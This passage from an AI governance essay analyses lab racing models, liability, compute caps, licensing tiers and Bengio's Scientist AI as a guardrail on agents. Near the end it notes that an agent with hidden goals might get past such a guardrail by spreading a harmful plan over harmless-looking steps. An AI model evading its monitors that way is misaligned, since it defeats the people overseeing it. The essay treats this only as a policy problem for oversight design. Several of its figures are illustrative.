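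Now consider a lab that could slow down enough to finish one month later. Let *V* be the amount by which cumulative hazard, the monthly hazard added up over the whole period, would fall if every lab did this. One lab out of *N* produces only *V*/*N* of that reduction. It also pays two costs. Its profits arrive a month later, which costs the monthly discount rate *r*, and its odds of winning get worse, which costs *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The lab will accept the delay only if *V*/*N* is at least as large as these costs combined. Multiplying by *N* gives the condition

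*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize share of one half, it is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If a common rule delays all the labs by a month, they get the whole reduction *V* and nobody's odds change. The delay is then worthwhile for them if *V* ≥ *r*, where *r* is 0.25% a month. A racing lab therefore needs 33 times as much extra safety to justify each month of delay as the three labs would under a common rule.

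| Arrangement | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

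The common rule in the last row gives the labs their highest combined payoff. It is so strict because slowing down further remains worthwhile for them until almost all capability research has stopped. The labs in Gan's model ignore harm to anyone else, so a rule designed for the public might be even stricter, or looser if the public would lose a lot by waiting for better AI.

Most of the pressure to race comes from the prize. If speed stopped affecting who wins, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. The rest of the pressure arises because labs don't count all of the hazard that their own research adds. If they had to count it first, removing the prize would account for only 39% of the reduction. The two causes reinforce each other, so the prize's share depends on which is removed first, and the average over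 both orders is about 65%. Publishing every discovery immediately would in principle remove both causes, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

Gan also works out what happens if one lab adopts a limit and the other two respond as they like.

| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab is restrained | Risk if all three are | Share of the common rule's benefit |
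|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

If one lab nearly stops its capability research, the risk falls by 18 percentage points and its rivals slow down a little. But that reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab, and the restrained lab gives up most of its chance of the prize. A voluntary promise by all three labs wouldn't last, because each would still gain by secretly speeding up.

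Requiring more safety research is a weaker remedy. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. The labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the rule would allow. Faster progress in safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous but no less useful for winning the prize, so the labs go faster. Gan gets a similar result by making safety research 25% more productive. The risk would fall to 63% if the labs kept their old speed, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits from September 2026, to leave the speed of the race unchanged.

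### How much depends on the inputs

Gan says the inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, and set *κ* to produce that share. The model therefore estimates how differently labs would behave under a common rule if they raced at that speed, without predicting that they will.

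The contrast is smaller when the danger is lower. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, and the racing hurdle is about seven times the common one instead of 33 times. If the chance is below roughly 12%, no value of *κ* can make the labs choose the assumed speed. The calibration also fails if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months. The labs also have to pick one research share and keep it, so they can't react when a rival pulls ahead, and they earn nothing from customers along the way.

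### From pace to design

Gan's common rule governs pace, so its month counts and probabilities don't apply to a rule on design, but some of the reasoning does. A lab that adopts a safer design also bears the whole performance penalty, receives only part of the benefit of lower shared risk, and may lose the prize.

A rough extension of Gan's formula estimates how much hazard a safer design must remove to be worth adopting if it makes a lab finish six months later. The estimate ignores any safety that the delay itself would bring. With the inputs above, a lab would adopt the design alone only if it removed at least 35% of the hazard from that lab's own systems. Under a rule that made all three labs adopt it, they would benefit if it removed at least about 1%. Many designs may fall between those two figures, and labs would benefit from adopting these together but not alone.

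This assumes that the rule slows every lab equally. A pace rule can come close by setting the same limit for everyone, but a ban on unrestricted agents would cost a company that sells personal assistants far more than one that sells diagnostic tools. The ban would change which companies are likely to win as well as how safely they compete, so those that lose most would have more reason to cheat or lobby against it.

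A design rule also does not limit how fast labs advance. If safer designs reduce the danger at each level of capability, labs may respond by advancing faster, as they do when safety research is compulsory. A rule that covers the systems labs use in their own research would have an opposing effect, because waiting for approvals would probably slow that research. But internal use is hard for a regulator to see, so *p* would be low where the gain from cheating may be highest.

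### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

The companies in these models are direct rivals. For many AI products, though, one company trains a general AI system and another adapts it for a particular setting, such as hospitals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard can reduce safety in this arrangement.

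In the basic example, the developer and the specialist each add safety to the product. Each receives half a unit of income for every unit of safety in the finished product, and pays a cost equal to the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, so the product's total safety is 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to sell products with a safety level of at least 0.4. The product's safety level is already 0.5, but the rule lowers it to 0.4. The developer knows that the specialist must reach the minimum whatever happens, so it can add no safety itself and leave the specialist to provide all of it. The developer's profit from safety rises from about 0.19 to 0.20, because it saves more in costs than it loses in income. The specialist then provides only the legal minimum.

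A floor below 0.375 wouldn't have this effect, because the developer would lose too much income. A floor above 0.5 would raise safety, unless it was so high that the companies abandoned the product. So a rule backfires only if it requires no more safety than the market already provides. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor will backfire whenever costs take this general form and both companies would spend something on both safety and performance without a rule. A rule that applies only to the general developer can't backfire in this way.

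A rule that applies to both companies at suitable levels can make both better off. Suppose the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1. Each company adds 0.5, the product is twice as safe as it was without a rule, and each earns 0.25 from safety instead of about 0.19. A promise wouldn't have achieved this, because once the developer had added its 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by adding only 0.25.

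The result concerns spending on safety, so it applies only indirectly to a rule that a system must wait for a person or stop at fixed limits, but the same temptation could still arise. If the law required hospitals to check every recommendation but required nothing of the company that trained the model, that company might spend less on preventing bad recommendations, and the people checking would have more errors to catch.

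## Can liability and compute caps make tool AI the cheaper choice?

Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* makes the fullest case for using law to make tool AI the better business choice. Aguirre first posted it in November 2023, and the fourth version, from March 2025, proposes combining reports on computation, caps on computation, stricter liability, and licences.

Beyond protecting tools, he wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, and to keep them from building artificial general intelligence (AGI) until they can show that it is safe. He would like companies to build tools instead.

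### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and gives a test for each. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Trading bots pass this test, but GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, fails. A system is strongly general if it has a wide scope and can do tasks nobody specifically trained it for. GPT-4 passes, but AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, fails. A system is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, though a general system must match them across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold passes and GPT-4 fails.

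Aguirre calls the combination of all three properties the triple intersection. A system that lacks one of them still needs people. AlphaFold, for example, can predict a protein's shape, but a biologist has to decide what to do with the prediction. A system with all three could replace the biologist.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts the same scheme, but cautions, on grounds of both safety and cost, that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are "not always reliable or competitive in practical applications".

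### The four instruments

Aguirre would require companies to report the computation behind any model that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total or ran faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of arithmetic. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can run at that speed, and they would take several months to reach the total. Companies could submit good-faith estimates every quarter at first, but cryptographic proof would later replace them.

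Aguirre's count is broader than the usual one because it includes the computation used to prepare the training data. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation), the computation used to train the larger model counts too. Reporting alone doesn't restrict anything, and legislators have already adopted similar compute thresholds for other duties. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) lists thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in EU law and 10²⁶ in California and New York.

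The caps would forbid any AI output that depends on more than 10²⁷ FLOP of computation, and any system that runs faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A computer running at the maximum speed would reach the maximum total in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Aguirre intends these capability rules mainly as a barrier to superintelligence. He calls them blunt because computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. He doubts that the caps would prevent AGI unless they were quite low.

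The liability rule and the licences are meant to steer design. Under strict liability, someone who causes harm has to pay for it even if they were careful. Courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, two examples from the law professor Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*. Aguirre would apply it to anyone who trains or operates a system in the triple intersection. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the responsible companies, which would then divide the bill among themselves. Aguirre argues that without these changes, victims would struggle to prove fault, because nobody fully understands how the systems work and many companies may have contributed to one.

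Licences would depend on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Aguirre proposes five tiers.

| Tier | Type of system | Requirements before training | Requirements before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depends on risk and use, possibly an approved safety case |
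| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, a permanent off-switch and other safeguards |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

An expert-level assistant that only answers questions would be in RT-2. If its developer let it act freely, it would move to RT-3, and the developer would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm. Nobody can currently do this for a leading model. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that today's techniques for quantifying safety can't provide strong assurances about how such models behave. So for now the RT-3 requirement would work much like a ban, and the price of an agent would hardly matter.

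### How a developer earns a safe harbour

A developer could qualify for the safe harbour, and so escape strict liability, by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, that it used little computation, or that it is provably safe or poses negligible risk. Credible estimates would be enough to show that it used little computation. To show any of the other conditions, the developer would have to write a safety case and get it approved by a government agency or an auditor accredited by that agency.

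Narrowness is probably the easiest of these claims to prove. For example, a company selling a program that finds tumours in chest X-rays more reliably than a radiologist can show that the program accepts only X-rays and returns only a marked image and a probability. The maker of a personal assistant that runs errands on its own could instead claim that the assistant is weak, if it runs them less well than a competent human would.

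The hardest case is a general assistant that gives expert answers in every field but takes no actions. Most people would call this a tool, and its developer would have to claim it is passive. Aguirre defines a passive system as one that can do very little without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification". But a short program that keeps asking the assistant for the next step can turn it into an agent, as it can with Scientist AI. If an auditor counts that program as a modest modification, the assistant isn't passive.

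Aguirre concedes much of this in a footnote. He writes that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training systems to be bad at planning or to avoid questions about what to do, but either would make the assistant less useful, because people often want a plan. The difficulty also weakens the licensing scheme, because his test for autonomy includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous. A regulator who applied the test literally might put the assistant in RT-3 alongside the agents, and its developer would then save nothing by leaving out the ability to act.

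A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can look for programs that use it as an agent and block them, but it loses that control if it publishes the model for anyone to download. Aguirre wants regulators to assume that people will remove any removable safeguard from widely available models. Deleting dangerous knowledge from a general model to make it narrower is not yet a dependable alternative. The best methods withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining, according to research cited in the *Singapore Consensus*.

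The definition of "weak" is also open to dispute. In the liability rules, Aguirre compares a system with human experts at its intended tasks, but in the licensing rules he compares them at the tasks it does best. Claude Fable 5.2 met a professional standard on about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Its developer could argue that it is weak at freelance work, and a victim's lawyer could reply that it is an expert programmer. Aguirre leaves the details to groups of companies working with non-profits and government agencies, so the industry would have a say in who escapes strict liability.

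A safe harbour can also depend on something other than an AI system's design. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes one for developers that join a system of private oversight. It would protect them from negligence claims and other civil suits over harm from users misusing their models, but not from claims over their own use of the models. A participating developer could build an agent and keep this protection, so the proposal gives tool AI no particular advantage.

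### What Aguirre assumes

Aguirre is confident about enforcement because so few companies make advanced AI chips. Only ASML makes the machines needed to produce them, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips. Security features in the chips could help governments monitor how much computation someone is using, but not whether a person approves the system's actions. Aguirre's reasoning therefore supports the caps and the reports much better than it supports the liability rule, which depends on auditors and courts.

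He also assumes that the losses from stopping short of AGI would be bearable, and writes that "we may lose surprisingly little". AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, so some very valuable systems would fall far below the caps. He cites the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models like GPT-4 could support 20 or 30 years of extraordinary growth even if nobody trained anything bigger. But Webb was talking about a halt to larger models, and would have allowed people to keep improving the existing ones. His view is therefore evidence of what we would lose under a compute cap, but little evidence of what we would lose by giving up autonomy.

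Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI, and that this is a real drawback. He argues that people can wait and still receive most of the benefits later, whereas a disaster could be permanent, but this will be less persuasive to someone who is already ill.

The third assumption is that temporary restrictions are enough. Aguirre wants them to delay AGI until people understand it well enough to decide whether to build it, but he doesn't say how long that would take.

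### When the harm is larger than the company

Strict liability should make a company count the harm its product may do as one of its own costs. It stops working properly when the company is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning that the harm is larger than its assets.

Suppose a company would earn $2 billion more a year from an agent than from a tool. The agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, and the tool has none. If a disaster happens, the courts order the company to pay for all the harm, but they can't collect more than it owns.

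| Harm in a disaster | Expected harm per year | Expected damages if the company has $20 billion | Expected damages if the company has $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $1 billion |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $0.2 billion | $5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $0.2 billion | $10 billion |

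The richer company will prefer the tool if a disaster would cost more than $200 billion. The poorer one will sell the agent in every row, because it can never expect to pay more than a tenth of what it gains. If *p* is the chance of a disaster, *H* the harm, *A* the company's assets and *G* the extra profit from the agent, the tool is the better choice only when

*p* × min(*H*, *A*) ≥ *G*.

Here that requires assets of at least $200 billion, or $400 billion if victims have only an even chance of winning in court.

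The limit also distorts a company's safety spending. A precaution that reduced the harm from $500 billion to $100 billion would be worth $4 billion a year to the public, but nothing to the poorer company, which would be bankrupt either way. In the last row, even the richer company would sell the agent if it earned an extra $30 billion a year instead of $2 billion, despite an expected harm of $100 billion.

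Joint and several liability helps with the problem of bankruptcy. If a cloud company with $1 trillion in assets hosted the poorer company's agent, victims might be able to claim from the host as well. The host would then have a reason to charge more for running agents or refuse to run them. Aguirre doesn't propose the rule for this purpose, but it may be more useful than the measures he does propose. It wouldn't help if a start-up ran its agent on its own computers.

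In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly survive a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. Such a bill would plausibly bankrupt many start-ups. Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. These judgments use figures from mid-2025, and Anthropic has grown much larger since then.

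Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concludes that competition for market share and overconfident founders do more than limited assets to make AI companies careless. This is plausible for a $20 billion accident at a large company. But Aguirre's main worry is a much larger disaster, which no company could pay for and which could leave nobody alive to sue.

### Insurance and punitive damages

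A government could require companies to carry insurance. If the poorer company in the example bought $20 billion of cover, victims could collect $40 billion, and the expected bill for a large disaster would rise to $0.4 billion a year, still only a fifth of the extra profit from the agent. Insurers might achieve more by inspecting the company and refusing to cover an agent without fixed limits. Trout thinks a specialised insurer created by law could do this well for catastrophic risks, which most existing policies largely exclude.

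In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. When an AI system caused a smaller accident, the court would also charge the developer for the risk of a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, and a one-in-five chance of a minor accident with the same underlying cause. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion a year, so the court should add $5 billion to the damages for each minor accident. A large company could pay that. But if the chance of catastrophe were 1% a year, the extra charge would have to be $500 billion, which the company could not pay.

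Another weakness, which Weil has pointed out, is that companies might learn to prevent the minor accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Society would then lose both the warnings and the payments those accidents produce. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only where the most cost-effective way to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A court would find that hard to judge for a new kind of system.

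Harvard Law School's notice for a talk by Weil, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), describes combining these punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues against three scholars who see liability as a stopgap until regulation arrives. Aguirre's view is closer to theirs.

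### Aguirre's replies

Aguirre expects ordinary lawsuits to take years and end in fines too small to matter to large companies. He therefore wants executives and board members to be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. The threat of prison doesn't depend on the company's assets, so this is his best answer to the problem of the $20 billion company. But directors who took sensible precautions, passed an audit and accepted a 1% risk might be guilty of neither offence. The threat would also do little to deter directors who were sure their agent was safe, because they wouldn't expect to end up in court.

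He also wants judges to be able to issue injunctions, which could halt a dangerous project before it did any harm and would work equally well against rich and poor companies. Someone would first have to discover the project and persuade a judge that it was dangerous. Compute reports would show that a large training run was under way, but not how much autonomy the finished system would have. Judges would also have to decide technical questions on which experts disagree, and if they did this often, they would be doing the work of a licensing agency without its staff.

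The last reply is to regulate AI directly. Aguirre writes that "liability is not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk" to the public, and that licences will have to prevent it instead. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, because civil courts act after the harm. Aguirre wants liability first because it is quicker to introduce. Developers are already liable for some of the damage they cause, so legislators could tighten the rules without writing detailed technical standards. The EU's AI Act, by comparison, took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force.

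This order is reasonable, but it relies on liability during the years when there would be no licences to prevent a catastrophe. Liability could still make a tool the cheaper choice in those years for a rich company worried about harms it could pay for, such as an agent emptying customers' bank accounts. A start-up with little to lose would have much less reason to change its plans.

### Agents that need little computation

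The weakest part of the scheme in late 2026 is the safe harbour for low computation. Aguirre sets its threshold at least ten times below the caps, so a system can qualify with up to 10²⁶ FLOP in total and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

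Some of those models might exceed the threshold under Aguirre's broader count, if Anthropic trained them on the output of larger ones. Any that stayed below it and ran slowly enough would avoid strict liability, however autonomous they were. Their developer would pay no more for harm than the developer of a tool, and so would lose the incentive to build a tool instead.

The proposed cap would not have restricted developers much so far either. Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of what Aguirre would allow. Developers have therefore been able to build powerful agents within that limit without switching to the more transparent designs he hopes a cap would encourage.

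That could change soon. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter guessed that Anthropic's next large model would need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would exceed the cap. backslashN had argued that McCandlish's figures were very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because developers outside the monitored data centres could catch up sooner. The commenter replied that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities turn out to require.

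AI companies are also considering limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this measure doesn't depend on the later stage, when a model learns to write code and solve problems. A tool and an agent built from the same base model would therefore have the same pretraining loss, so a limit on it could slow the field down but couldn't make developers prefer the tool.

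Lowering the safe harbour's compute threshold would fix part of Aguirre's plan, and his wording allows it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for regulating large developers' models. At that level, many more agents would need another way to escape strict liability, but so would many tools, since Epoch AI had already counted 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP by about mid-2025. GPT-4 is one of them. Its developer could still have claimed that it was weak or passive, but would have had to prepare a safety case. A more direct fix would be to stop accepting low computation as sufficient grounds for the safe harbour when a system is plainly a capable, general agent.

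## Does Scientist AI need regulation in order to be adopted?

Aguirre's scheme would reward any system with limited enough autonomy. Bengio proposes a specific system, Scientist AI, and in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. Companies could sell Scientist AI instead of agents, but they would then leave the market for delegated work to their rivals. Or they could keep selling agents and use Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it. Companies would give up much less by using it as a guardrail, so they might adopt it under weaker legal pressure, or none.

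### How it works

Suppose a hospital notices that patients on a new drug fall more often than other patients. The world model in a Scientist AI would generate several theories, for example that the drug causes dizziness, or that doctors mostly give it to frail people. It would weight each theory by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. In the version that Bengio and colleagues set out in 2025, each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory that takes 10 more bits than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

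The inference machine answers questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose the dizziness theory has a weight of 70% and the frailty theory 30%, and a doctor asks whether a patient would fall less often without the drug. If the chance is 80% under the dizziness theory and 10% under the frailty theory, the answer is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59%. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would answer 80%, which is overconfident.

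Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one state of the world to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. They argue that neither part of a Scientist AI would have such preferences, because training would reward only a good fit to a fixed set of data, not the effects of its answers. Each question also has a single correct probability, given the data and the starting weights, so the system has no room to choose an answer for its effects. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next.

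Much of the training data would be text by people who have goals, and a system that imitated them might pick up their goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes labelling most text as a record of who said what. "The drug is safe" would become "the manufacturer said that the drug is safe", and the system would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares such a system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

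### LawZero's safety proof

The 2026 paper calls the system that answers questions the Predictor. Its main result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one likely to cause serious harm even with a guardrail in place. Under the paper's assumptions,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among possible ones that score equally well in training, and *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. For example, if one in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

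Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. They argue that *C* is small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Both claims rest on argument, not measurement, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. The proof does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or any agent that someone builds on top of the Predictor.

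LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. If that is right, making the Predictor honest doesn't make its predictions worse. But a perfectly accurate Predictor could still lose customers to an agent, because it only gives probabilities, while an agent can carry out tasks such as booking a flight. So the result leaves the performance penalty largely unchanged.

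The paper also sets out requirements for sorting text into facts and claims, the first step in building the system, but it doesn't give a finished method for doing so. A legislature that wanted to make Scientist AI compulsory would therefore have had no complete design to require when the paper came out in July 2026.

### As a replacement for agents

Scientific research is probably where a Scientist AI could replace an agent at the lowest cost. It would propose competing theories and suggest the experiments most likely to tell them apart. People would run them and add the results to its data. Bengio and colleagues point out that most research stays within one field, so versions that know only that field might be enough for now.

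A company that sells coding agents or personal assistants would lose far more. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (2026), Goldman's Fortune article based on an interview with Bengio, reports that most of the leading companies are heading towards agents. A year earlier, Bengio said that agents were where these companies could "make the fast buck", and that the pressure to automate work was "irresistible". If so, replacing agents with Scientist AI would require a rule that binds every competitor. Bengio, Michael Cohen and others have proposed one such rule, a ban on some kinds of agent.

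Such a rule depends on a regulator being able to find forbidden agents wherever they run, including those that users make by putting a predictor in a loop, and on the public accepting the loss of products that millions of people have signed up for. It also has to last until researchers know whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. Bengio and colleagues hope that Scientist AI will help answer that question, but nobody knows how long that would take.

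### The cost of checking 1,000 actions

A Scientist AI working as a guardrail would block an action if its chance of violating any plausible reading of the safety rules is above a set threshold.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm. The system withholds the answer. It also estimates how likely the same harm would be if it released nothing, so each check takes two estimates of harm.

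Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions during a large job, and 10 of them would do harm. Running the agent costs 10 cents an action, or $100 in total. If the guardrail is an equally large model and each estimate costs another 10 cents, the checks cost $200. A person then spends five minutes reviewing each blocked action, at $1 a minute. The error rates in the table are invented.

| Block if the chance of harm is above | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions blocked | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
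|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 (about 1%) | 6 of 10 | $80 | $380 |
| 1% | 50 (about 5%) | 8 of 10 | $290 | $590 |
| 0.2% | 200 (about 20%) | 9 of 10 | $1,045 | $1,345 |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% stops two more harmful actions for $210, or $105 each. Lowering it again stops only one more, for $755. At that point the guardrail costs more than having a person approve all 1,000 actions at a minute each, which would cost $1,100 including the agent's computation. But the person would have to stay alert for almost 17 hours.

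Stricter thresholds also cause longer delays. If the agent stops for every review, the reviews add 80 minutes at the loosest threshold and more than 17 hours at the strictest, or several working days if the reviewer works only during the day.

Computation could also cost more. The Predictor can answer at once, or it can reason more slowly by averaging over several explanations. If it used 10 explanations for each estimate, at 10 cents per explanation, the checks would cost $2,000 instead of $200. A company would presumably save the slower method for actions that looked risky.

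The way developers define the threshold matters as well. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues compares odds. If *p* is the chance of harm when the system releases an answer and *b* is the chance when it doesn't, the system withholds the answer when

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − ln[*b*/(1 − *b*)] > *α*,

where *α* is the limit that people have chosen. In the toxin example, with an assumed *b* of 5%, the left-hand side is about 2.1. An answer that raised a risk from one in a million to ten in a million would score slightly higher, at 2.3, even though it added very little danger. A single strict limit could therefore block a lot of nearly harmless answers, so developers would probably need different limits for different harms.

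### Whether the guardrail must match the agent

A clever agent might find a harmful plan that a weaker guardrail would miss. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that the guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it checks. If they are right, every new frontier agent needs a new guardrail of similar ability, and someone has to pay to train it.

A weaker guardrail could still be useful. Checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, and a reviewer who can't write software may still notice that a command would delete the customer database. A guardrail can also block whatever it can't assess. Suppose a weaker guardrail evaluates an action that a highly capable one would correctly rate as harmless. It gives equal weight to two theories, one with a 4% chance of harm and one with none, so its estimate is 2%. Under a 1% threshold it blocks the action, and its weakness leads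 to an unnecessary review rather than an accident.

Those reviews can cancel the savings from a smaller model. In the example, a guardrail that cost a tenth as much to run would save $180, but 36 extra reviews would use that up.

Caution helps only if the guardrail's estimates reflect its uncertainty, and an agent might get past the guardrail by spreading a harmful plan over many steps that each look harmless. Bengio and colleagues concede that more research is needed on agents that hide their goals. They suspect that stronger guarantees would also require limits on how developers build the agent. If so, a rule requiring only a guardrail wouldn't be enough.

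The short-term plan for Scientist AI is to adapt an existing language model to estimate risks. This could produce a capable guardrail much sooner, but the guardrail would be built on a model that learned by imitating people, which the full design is supposed to avoid. The 2026 safety proof assumes a different kind of training, so it wouldn't cover this version.

If the law required a guardrail to be as capable as the agent it guards, and guardrails fell behind, companies would have to hold back their newest agents until the guardrails caught up. The requirement would then limit how fast companies could release agents, giving them a strong reason to lobby for a lower standard, especially if a foreign rival didn't have to wait.

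### Whether companies would adopt it anyway

Some guardrails already seem to have few enough drawbacks to spread without a law. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested guardrails with fixed, programmed rules on agents with specialised jobs. The agents broke the relevant rules in 20% to 78% of task runs when they had no guardrails. Adding the guardrails made those violations impossible, and the agents did their work at least as well. A company that sells a customer-service agent has good commercial reasons to add similar guardrails.

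Programmed rules work when someone can state exactly what to forbid, such as any refund above $500. Scientist AI is meant for harms that nobody has listed in advance, which are harder to block without also blocking harmless outputs. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guardrail for a language model can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't show how often this would happen in practice, so the loss might be small, but a law that required guardrails to block every forbidden output could be very expensive to obey.

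BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out that the guardrail will protect people only if AI companies choose to deploy it. Even if they do, they might set the threshold too loosely. Suppose each harmful action in the example costs the company $300 in refunds and costs other people $5,000. The company gains by lowering the threshold from 10% to 1%, because it spends $210 to avoid $600 of losses. Lowering it further to 0.2% would cost the company $755 and save it only $300, so it would stop at 1%, although the public would want the stricter setting because it would spare other people another $5,000 in losses.

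So a low price makes companies more likely to install a guardrail, but it doesn't make them run it strictly. Competition could push them to loosen it further, since an agent that stops less often is more pleasant to use. In this example, a rule about the threshold, or liability for the whole $5,300, would lead the company to run the guardrail strictly. Liability would be less effective for a disaster whose damage exceeds the company's assets.

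A regulator could enforce a threshold more easily than a ban on agents, at least for products on sale. It could run test actions through the guardrail, count how many the guardrail blocked, and inspect records of real decisions. The regulator would have much more trouble finding out whether a company had switched the guardrail off for agents used inside its own laboratories. The rule would also have to last for as long as people couldn't trust unchecked agents, and the regulator would need new tests as the agents improved.

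### Bengio on public rules and public money

Bengio's 2025 paper says that preventing misuse of Scientist AI will also take legislation, legal incentives and international treaties. In the January 2026 Fortune interview, Bengio said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because he had become very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals. But he warned that a safe method could still do damage "in the wrong hands for political reasons". He also said that many leaders of AI companies share his concerns, while OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do any good.

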